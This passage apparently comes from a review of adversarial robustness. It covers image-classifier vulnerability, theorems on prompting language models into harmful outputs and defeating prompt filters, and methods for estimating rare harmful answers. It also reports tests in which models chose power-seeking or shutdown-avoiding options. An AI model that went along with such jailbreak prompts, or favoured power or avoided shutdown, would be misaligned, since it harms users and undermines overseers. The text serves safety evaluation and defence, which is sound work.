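| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boxes, lower error rate | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Flat boundary | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Hardened classifier | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The hardened MNIST classifier seemed close to the limit when the limit was estimated with boxes, but the flat boundary showed that the limit was much lower. For CIFAR-10, the distribution of the images forces at most about one extra error per 100 images at an error rate of 5%. The hardened classifier started from a higher error rate and made 40 extra errors per 100 images under attack. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these image sets.

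Their result has the same weakness as Pal and colleagues' theorem, because it proves that a robust classifier exists without showing how to train one. The hypothetical classifier labels every image correctly except those beyond the flat boundary, so building it requires knowing the correct labels in advance. Neither method uses the images' labels to find its error set, which may therefore be nothing like a real classifier's mistakes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential for understanding these limits.

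### Errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error

Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the objection that photographs occupy almost none of the cube. They add a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the data some volume, so the cube theorem applies again. But its guarantee is extremely weak. Moving each value of one CIFAR-10 image by a random amount of up to 8 steps either way spreads the image over so little of the cube that its density is about 10³⁶⁹³. At that density, the theorem guarantees an error only within a distance of about 52, while the cube's longest diagonal is 55. Even a class of a billion such images, all far apart, would have a density of about 10³⁶⁸⁴.

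Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, also added noise, but they measured how often the classifier errs on the noisy images. This error rate predicts fairly well how far an ordinary image is from its nearest error.

The simplest case is a flat boundary at a distance d from an image. Suppose someone adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Whether a noisy copy crosses the boundary depends only on how far the noise moves it straight towards the boundary. That movement is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If a share μ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, then

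d = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ),

which is 2.326σ when μ is 1%.

The whole noise vector is much longer. Each of its n values adds σ² on average to the squared length, so the length is about σ√n. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, which gives a length of about 388σ. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 167 times as far from the original image as the boundary, which is 2.326σ away. If σ is 0.1, the noisy copies are about 38.8 from the original and the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

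This ratio changes only slowly as errors in noise become rarer. If only one noisy copy in a million crosses the boundary, a typical copy is still 82 times as far away as the boundary. In three dimensions, the boundary would be farther away than a typical noisy copy even at an error rate of 1%.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks and two networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network fit the formula least well, and its errors were somewhat farther away than predicted.

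The prediction can still be poor for a single image. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

A theorem about the noisy copies applies to every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If the error rate in noise is μ, with μ below a half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, which applies because the tester draws the noise from a normal distribution. The result therefore holds however little of the cube photographs occupy. In all five networks, the measured distances were already close to this maximum, so errors could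 hardly have been farther from the noisy copies without becoming rarer.

Random testing can therefore give a useful estimate of the distance to the nearest error if the tester samples noisy copies of a photograph, since a sample of ordinary photographs reveals little about that distance. Testing with noise can also expose defences that only make errors harder to find. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had blocked standard attacks by depriving them of useful feedback, without moving the errors any farther away, and found that none of them reduced errors on noisy images.

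The prediction fails for at least one network, an MNIST classifier. Adversarial training made it more robust to small deliberate changes but no better at handling noise, because its decision boundary is far from flat. Errors on noisy images are also hard to eliminate. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images labelled 99.9% of those images correctly but only 77.5% of new noisy ones.

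### The best classifiers and human vision

Bunzel collected results for standard image sets from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers. For each set, the table gives the most robust classifier and the best score of any ordinary classifier on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Image set and largest change | Best ordinary classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, under attack |
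|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, but the newest classifier on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so later work may have improved on these scores.

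Pal and colleagues describe human vision as very good, though imperfect, at withstanding changes that people can hardly see. If people give the same answer before and after such a change, their accuracy does not fall under attack. Attacks lower the accuracy of the most robust classifiers by 8 to 30 percentage points, and these classifiers also do worse than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The best networks outscore people on some of these image sets when the images are unaltered, although Ford and colleagues found that the networks still make mistakes that no person would.

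### Why larger images are easier to attack

Comparing MNIST with photographs changes both the content and the dimension of the images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by shrinking the same large images to several sizes. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, as well as AI-generated pictures that a classifier had to match to the program that made them.

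They first measured how localised each class is by fitting a tight box around its images. For the seeds, a typical class occupied about 10⁻¹⁰⁷⁰ of the cube at 32 × 32 pixels and about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁰⁰ at 96 × 96. The other two sets showed the same pattern. These volumes are rough estimates. The method needs more images than dimensions, so they filled out each class with flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies, in some cases starting from only 300 photographs. A fuller sample might need larger boxes, but their volume would have to grow by more than a thousand orders of magnitude before the cube theorem guaranteed anything for changes as small as those that fool these networks.

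The images were nevertheless easier to attack at higher resolution. The researchers trained 192 networks of four designs, with and without defences, and compared the most robust network at each image size from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Fooling the most robust network on 90% of the food photographs it had labelled correctly took a typical change of about 4.5 steps out of 255 per pixel value at 64 × 64, but about 1.9 steps at 400 × 400. The researchers measured mean squared change, which fell about 6-fold for the food photographs and more than 20-fold for the AI-generated pictures.

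The measured falls in mean squared change lie between the predictions of two simple accounts. The larger images have 39 times as many values as the smaller ones, so the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold if the total length of the necessary change had stayed the same, as the cube theorem suggests for evenly spread data. For digits enlarged by copying pixels, the best possible classifier would show no fall.

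Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that forcing one particular wrong label takes only slightly more change to an image than forcing any wrong label, and that the difference shrinks as images grow. They conclude that high input dimension is a fundamental factor in adversarial examples, but leave open whether it works through geometry and the distribution of the data or through the design of the networks. Training may also play a part, because the networks for larger images had many more inputs but no more original photographs to learn from, and Shafahi and colleagues had already found that poor training can make larger images easier to attack.

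### Which claims survive

The geometric theorems are correct, but they do not show that photographs must have adversarial examples. Photographs are too localised for the cube theorem to apply, and the flat boundaries that Prescott and colleagues found show that errors need not be close to most images. The geometric view is better supported for noisy images, because any classifier that errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph has errors very close to at least half of those copies.

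Those who think real data escape the theorems can still argue that robust image classifiers are possible, and human vision supports that claim. But nobody has trained a classifier close to the measured limits, and it is not known whether training can reach them. Larger images are also still easier to attack, despite localisation.

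## The view that a language model can be prompted into anything it could say

The theorems about images assume that an attacker starts from an ordinary picture and changes it slightly, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can enter any text. Some theorists argue that a prompt for almost any unwanted behaviour must exist, because safety training makes the behaviour rare without removing it. In their best-known argument, they use probability instead of geometry and treat a prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model should continue.

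### Why the image theorems do not carry over

The distance to an error matters for images because the right label depends on the original picture. Turning a cat into a dog changes the right label too, so researchers allow only changes that people can hardly see. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of research on attacks, that a language model should never give harmful answers, whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Some of the resulting failures are trivial. For example, a model that repeats a harmful passage on request has technically failed, but the user already had the passage.

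Text is made of tokens, which are words or parts of words. One token can't be changed gradually into another, the way a pixel value can be changed by one step in 255. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) note in *Mission Impossible* that people can notice any change to a prompt.

Counting replaced tokens gives a distance between strings, and the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues then applies to strings of independent random tokens. If one in a million such strings of 1,000 tokens causes a failure, the average string is at most about 83 replacements away from one that does. But random tokens are gibberish, and the tokens of real sentences are far from independent. The distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it.

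### Behavior Expectation Bounds

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) avoid the need for a distance by scoring each sentence from −1 for the worst behaviour to +1 for the best. They then use their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, to consider how far a prompt can lower the average score of the model's next sentence.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Wolf and colleagues write this distribution as a mixture:

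P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. The parts might reflect different sources of training text, some abusive and some polite. In this picture, safety training reduces α.

A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds of the ill-behaved part against the well-behaved part are

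α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the prompt's probability under P₋ divided by its probability under P₊. A prompt that is more typical of ill-behaved text gives P₋ more weight in what comes next.

The ill-behaved part is *β-distinguishable* if, in text sampled from it, each new sentence raises the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio by more than β on average, however long the text already is. Each sentence then typically multiplies the odds by at least e^β. The framework also requires the ill-behaved part to stay ill-behaved, which means its average score is at most some negative number γ after every prompt.

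Suppose that α is one in a million and that each sentence of the prompt is twice as probable under P₋ as under P₊.

| Sentences in the prompt | Likelihood ratio | Weight of the ill-behaved part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51% |
| 25 | 34 million | 97% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 99.9% |

When α is one in a million, a prompt needs 20 sentences to have an even chance of succeeding. Reducing α to one in a billion adds only ten more. So even if random testing without a prompt had put α below one in a million, a prompt of 20 sentences could still succeed about half of the time.

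The main theorem states that for any positive ε, some prompt of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the average score below γ + ε. In the example, β is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so 26 sentences are enough for ε = 0.1. The proof can be put in four steps:

1. Among prompts of n sentences sampled from P₋, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio averages more than nβ, so at least one prompt exceeds that value.
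2. After such a prompt, the weight of P₊ is at most e^(−nβ)/α.
3. P₋ scores at most γ and P₊ at most 1, so the model's average score is at most γ plus twice the weight of P₊.
4. At the stated length, the weight of P₊ is at most ε/4, which keeps the score below γ + ε.

This length is an upper bound on what is needed, so shorter prompts may work. Wolf and colleagues also prove that when the likelihood ratio does not vary too much, most prompts sampled from P₋ succeed if they are long enough.

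Some common precautions raise the limit without removing it. A developer's fixed instructions at the start of a conversation raise it roughly in proportion to their length. The model's own polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so an attacker has to outweigh them. Generating k answers and returning the best one raises the limit by (ln k)/β sentences, or ten sentences in the example when k is 1,000.

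### A geometric argument about answers

Su and colleagues keep the geometry of the image theorems but apply it to the model's answers instead of its inputs. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the way of asking for it. The concept determines which answers are relevant, and the attacker may change only the query.

Suppose a harmful concept has n possible answers, some harmful and some safe. The model's probabilities for these answers add up to 1, so they define a point in a *simplex*, which is a triangle when n = 3. The harmful zone contains every point where the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. If the model's point is at the edge of this zone, an attacker needs about 1/p samples on average to get one harmful answer.

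The proof assumes that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and that the attacker can move the model's point a distance ε towards the harmful zone. For a model chosen at random from those that training might produce, the attacker then succeeds with probability at least

1 − D(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))).

Φ(a) is roughly the share of the simplex in the harmful zone. D is the highest density of trained models at any safe point the attacker can't reach, relative to an even spread over the simplex. If six of 1,001 answers are harmful, p = 1% and ε = 0.1, the guarantee is 94% when D = 1 and 42% when D = 10, and there is no guarantee when D is above about 17.

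The result therefore depends on ε and D, which the theorem doesn't specify. In the image theorems, the researcher chooses the limit ε. Here, ε is how far a reworded prompt can move the model's answers, which safety training tries to restrict. D is high whenever training reliably concentrates the model's answers on refusals, as it is meant to. A model can give nearly all of its probability to a single refusal, however many alternatives there are. This weakens Su and colleagues' argument that training can't achieve such concentration because people can write only a limited number of safe answers, while harmful ones are far more numerous.

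Experiments by Su and colleagues support one of the theorem's assumptions. Standard safety training penalises a model for moving far from its earlier answers, including its answers to harmful requests. Su and colleagues changed the penalty for harmful requests so that it no longer preserved those answers. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the average success rate of 11 types of attack fell from 42% to 37%. On 100 requests from AdvBench, it fell from 28% to 21%. This suggests that standard safety training preserves some harmful answers, but it doesn't test the theorem.

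### Whether real models are mixtures of this kind

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues assumes that one part of the mixture stays both ill-behaved and distinguishable after every prompt. The mixture equation itself adds no assumption, because any distribution can be written as a mixture. A text generator that ignores its prompt and produces an unwanted sentence one time in a million doesn't meet the assumption, because no prompt can raise that sentence's probability. The theorem applies to models that adapt to their context, and this ability to adapt is also what makes language models useful.

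Wolf and colleagues tested the framework on a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Nobody can extract the parts of a real model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly in place of P₋. For agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20, which means each sentence multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. The fitted values implied that about three sentences would change the model's behaviour, and it did change at around that length. Across the traits they studied, ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30, so α was between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion.

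These tests concerned traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, not dangerous instructions. They also don't show that the mixture exists, since a model could come to imitate the manner of its prompt in some other way.

Before safety training, the model's β was only about a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out. If training cut α from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised β fivefold, the number of sentences needed for even odds would fall by 40%.

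*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares a formula based on Bayes' rule with measurements of how models adapt to their context. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction training had lowered the initial weight of unsafe behaviour, but with enough context the estimated weight still rose close to its maximum. But across seven instruction-trained models, including this one, formulas not based on Bayes' rule fitted about equally well, so Arora and colleagues do not claim that language models are Bayesian.

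Their experiments on small artificial models also suggest that training can do more than reweight. A little further training mainly changed the weights on different kinds of text. More training also damaged what the model had learned about the disfavoured kind, though larger models needed more of it before that kind of text stopped coming back.

### Whether anyone can find the prompt

The proof constructs its prompt by sampling from P₋, which no attacker can do directly. The stand-in for P₋ was good enough for personality traits, so in those cases the prompts existed and could be found. The method is less useful for obtaining secret knowledge, because training a stand-in with that knowledge requires text that already contains it.

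Without such a stand-in, an attacker has to search. Rando and colleagues report that automatic search over text is often little better than random search, and that human experts have found many of the strongest attacks. An attacker may therefore need far more effort than the theorem's short prompts suggest.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove a broader existence result in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. Most modern language models consist of blocks that add a correction of limited size to their input vectors. To produce a target y, a block needs an input x equal to y minus the correction at x. Since the correction is limited, the rule "y minus the correction" sends every point of a large enough ball to a point in the same ball. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a continuous rule leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the required input, however the model was trained.

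Jiang and Haghtalab's search on GPT-2, a small older model, found inputs for all 45 target sentences, 25 of which were strings of random words, in about ten seconds per token. But the inputs are arbitrary vectors, which may not correspond to words a user could type. They also prove that when a model feeds each output vector back in as its next input, some sequences of outputs are impossible. Their result therefore doesn't show that every answer has a prompt. An attacker who wants an exact text must also know it beforehand.

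### Behaviour that training has removed

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues guarantees nothing if α is zero, but it still applies if α is extremely small. With a likelihood ratio of 2 per sentence, a prompt would need only about 332 sentences to bring an α of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to even odds, and current models can read much longer prompts.

Developers can try to keep a model from learning the unwanted material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch did not acquire the targeted knowledge when researchers removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. The classifier that reviewed suspect documents used about 0.83% as much computing as the training run. A prompt might still get such a model to attempt an answer, but the model would lack the facts it needed.

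Filtering a model's training data can leave traces of the unwanted material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an earlier case in which developers could still elicit basic French from a filtered model with a suitable context. Unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that removes whole documents either misses some of it or discards useful text. Such filtering may reduce α and the quality of the unwanted answers without eliminating either.

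### Models with filters around them

Both theorems apply to a model on its own, but companies often add filters that block suspicious prompts or answers. Wolf and colleagues cover a system that returns the best of several answers, but not one that can refuse to return any of them.

In this framework, an ideal prompt filter would work well. The guaranteed prompts succeed only because they are far more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and a filter could detect this difference. If it blocked every prompt with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more, the weight of the ill-behaved part in the worked example could never exceed about 0.1%. The ratio averages at most 1 over prompts sampled from P₊, so the filter would block at most one in 1,000 of those prompts. Real filters can only approximate this, because nobody knows the two distributions and real users' prompts may resemble neither.

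*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it guards can protect every possible model. For any varied source of innocent prompts, the paper constructs a model and a source of harmful prompts that such a filter can't tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are messages that take a fixed amount of computing to open. A similar theorem covers filters on answers, even those that run for longer than the model, but it matters only where harm is hard to recognise from the answer itself.

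Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct for prompt filters may be contrived. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee for these kinds of filters but don't show that an attacker can defeat the filters around any particular model.

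## The view that rare failures can be forecast from samples

The rule of three counts each trial only as a pass or a failure, but a prompt that gets a refusal may have an elicitation probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion. Some researchers argue that measuring these probabilities lets testers predict failures across far more prompts than they have tried.

### What a refusal hides

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models with safety training. They first looked at the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had an automated judge score them.

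| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, likeliest tokens only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from judging errors, as in the Llama 2 tests by Nguyen and colleagues. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

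In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this sampling by using the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a continuation's tokens gives the probability of the whole continuation. There are too many continuations to check them all, so their method, *bounded continuation analysis*, follows only the most likely ones. It keeps at most two next tokens at each step and stops after eight tokens, which leaves at most 2⁸ = 256 continuations. Another language model judges which of these are harmful, and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

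Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to four open models and 100 harmful requests. All four models refused every request when they always picked the most likely token, so they would score as equally safe on a test that used one such answer per request. However, the probability of a harmful continuation was 21.1% for Mistral-7B, 0.4% for both Qwen2.5 models and 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

These figures leave out any harm on the discarded paths, and eight tokens are only a few words, so the judge often has to guess how an answer will continue. To check the method, the researchers sampled 100 answers for each of 540 pairs of a request and a known jailbreak, and had a different judge score them. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models. The method therefore ranks prompts by risk reasonably well, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the rate itself.

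### From ten scores to a forecast

A developer who has measured the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts may want to know the highest probability to expect among the next 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts this by extrapolating from the highest probabilities in the test.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that a fraction 1/n of prompts meet or exceed. Among n random prompts, on average one has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n), so Q(n) is the forecast for the highest probability among them.

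Probabilities cannot rise above 1, so a straight line through them would eventually give impossible values. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, and 50% has a score of 0.37.

The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three distributions. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above x shrinks exponentially as x grows, so the logarithm of that share falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores behave this way. They justify this by analogy with the way a language model's average error falls with more training, so whether to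 accept the assumption depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Fit the line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative.
2. Let ψₙ be the score that a share 1/n of prompts exceeds. Then S(ψₙ) = 1/n, so −ln n = aψₙ + b.
3. Solving for the score gives ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.
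4. Converting the score back to a probability gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

(The paper prints ln n − b in the third step, which has the wrong sign.)

Together, the last two steps give −ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the top 1% of prompts reach an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 13.82 to 9.21, which is two-thirds of its earlier value, and it is forecast to shrink to two-thirds again with each further tenfold increase in n.

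| Share of prompts | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability reached |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 13.82 | 1 in a million |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.14 | 0.22% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.09 | 1.7% |

Even the worst of 1,000 prompts would probably have passed a test of several hundred answers, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is one harmful answer in 60. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give a rate of 99.6%.

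The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. If the true figure for the top 0.1% were half or twice as large, the forecast would be 0.6% or 3.9%. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 0.1% is a single prompt, which is why Jones and colleagues fit the line to ten prompts. The fit still depends on which prompts happened to be in the test.

The same line also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers many different prompts once each. If the line in the example holds for rarer prompts too, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million, and a million prompts would have a 74% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. About 90% of the harmful answers would come from the worst 0.1% of prompts.

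### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts, and the researchers discarded those that already contained the key part of the answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from another 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the true value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

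When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts outside a factor of ten were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all of the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. This simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. Moving from 100 to 1,000 test prompts reduced the line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude but barely helped the simpler method, which relies mostly on typical prompts.

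The gap was wider when the researchers forecast how many prompts would exceed a given probability, such as 50%, after a test in which none had. With 1,000 test prompts, the line's forecasts were off by 0.76 orders of magnitude on average, and the simpler method's by about four.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed wording of a harmful answer, because a single run of the model is enough to calculate it exactly, but a model can convey the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted every answer that contained a key term. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing such an answer would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but 100 answers cannot measure a probability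 much below 1%, so there was less room for large errors.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method without any attacker. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, as companies do when they adapt a model to a task, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, in the cases that matter most, where no tested instructions had made the model favour the misaligned choice.

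### Estimating probabilities too small to count

Measuring the elicitation probabilities themselves can require a lot of sampling. To estimate a probability p to within about 10% by counting, a tester needs about 100/p answers. For a probability of one in a billion, that is 10¹¹ answers to a single prompt.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, let q(x) be the same for the altered model, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The original model's probability of a harmful answer is

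Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the altered model, in which each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x). The estimate is therefore correct on average if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives one in every five. If each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. In 500 answers from the altered model there will be about 100 harmful ones, so the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, a tester would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

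Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adjusting the original models' internal activations to reduce refusals. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much smaller probabilities by training the altered model for each event. They used GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. Most of their events were the appearance of a particular token in the output, because they could calculate its true probability from the model's token probabilities. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of the estimates made with 128 samples each were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

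Training the altered model takes computing, so the method saves computing overall only for very rare events. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method's total computing was less than 1/800 of what plain sampling needs. For an event that happens about once in 400 outputs, the method needed about 60 times as much computing as plain sampling.

### Failures that the altered model misses

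The main danger in importance sampling is that the altered model may rarely produce some kinds of failure. In the example above, suppose that 99% of the original model's harmful answers were of a second kind that the altered model almost never gives. A sample of 500 would usually contain none of them, and the estimate would be 100 times too low. The estimate would still be correct on average over a vast number of repetitions, because the second kind would occasionally turn up and receive an enormous weight. But a tester who runs the test once would see a consistent set of harmful answers and have no reason to doubt the estimate. Yang and colleagues note that testers cannot rule this out from the samples alone.

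In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story. The result was within 4% of the figure from plain sampling. They then lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, which made toxic stories almost seven times as common, and reused the same samples. The new estimate was 58% too low because the altered model that generated the samples had specialised in the kind of story that met the original definition.

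Yang and colleagues add that the true probability of realistic failures is unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it. The most accurate results are therefore for artificial events, and nobody can yet confirm a one-in-a-billion estimate for behaviour such as deleting a user's data.

### Sampling in stages

Another approach is to break a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one in ten samples passes the first of six thresholds, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the probability of passing all six is one in a million. Each stage needs only enough samples to measure a rate of one in ten.

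*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a version called adaptive multilevel splitting. The method starts with a population of samples and scores each by how close it is to a failure. At every stage, it discards the lowest-scoring samples and replaces them with randomly varied copies of the survivors. The final estimate is the product of the shares that survived each stage.

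They applied it to very small models and measured a failure rate over random inputs, instead of over different answers to one prompt. They counted a failure when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular rare token. These failures had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over the inputs often found no input that triggered the failure and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead varied the model's internal activations, which avoids this problem but requires a statistical description of which activations are typical. Any error in that description biases the result.

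When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the paper's method was ahead on two of three models and nearly level on the third. Another method, which tended to overestimate, did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily than overestimates.

Liu and colleagues apply staged sampling to answers while the model is still writing them. They might start with 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001. If two of them look likely to turn harmful, their combined weight is 0.002. The method could replace these two with 250 copies, each with a weight of 0.000008, and drop some of the others to make room. The model then continues each answer separately, so all of the text still comes from the original model. Copying never changes a group's total weight, so the weights of the finished harmful answers add up to an estimate that is correct on average.

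On one toxic-story task, plain sampling of about a million stories gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. That rate is based on 13 toxic stories, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter. The best versions of the new method averaged between 1.2 and 1.3 in 100,000 over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the estimate. These versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy. A version that grouped the unfinished stories only by how toxic they were so far needed more than twice as many.

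On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method's errors ranged from 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' importance sampling. These failures were fairly common, with rates from 0.25% to 3.8%.

Both approaches can also miss the rarest events. Yang and colleagues tested the sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which works towards a rare output by repeatedly changing parts of earlier ones. In their tests, it found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

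### What a forecast says about a searcher

A forecast applies to new prompts from the same source as the tested ones. Developers can draw test prompts from past use or a trial release, but people may use a more capable model for different things. Jones and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts stay accurate when the prompts change, and they studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers.

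Even a small search over paraphrases of a prompt can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers also sampled 100 new answers to each of 100 requests. The original wording produced a harmful answer for 11% of the requests, and the worst paraphrase did so for 61%.

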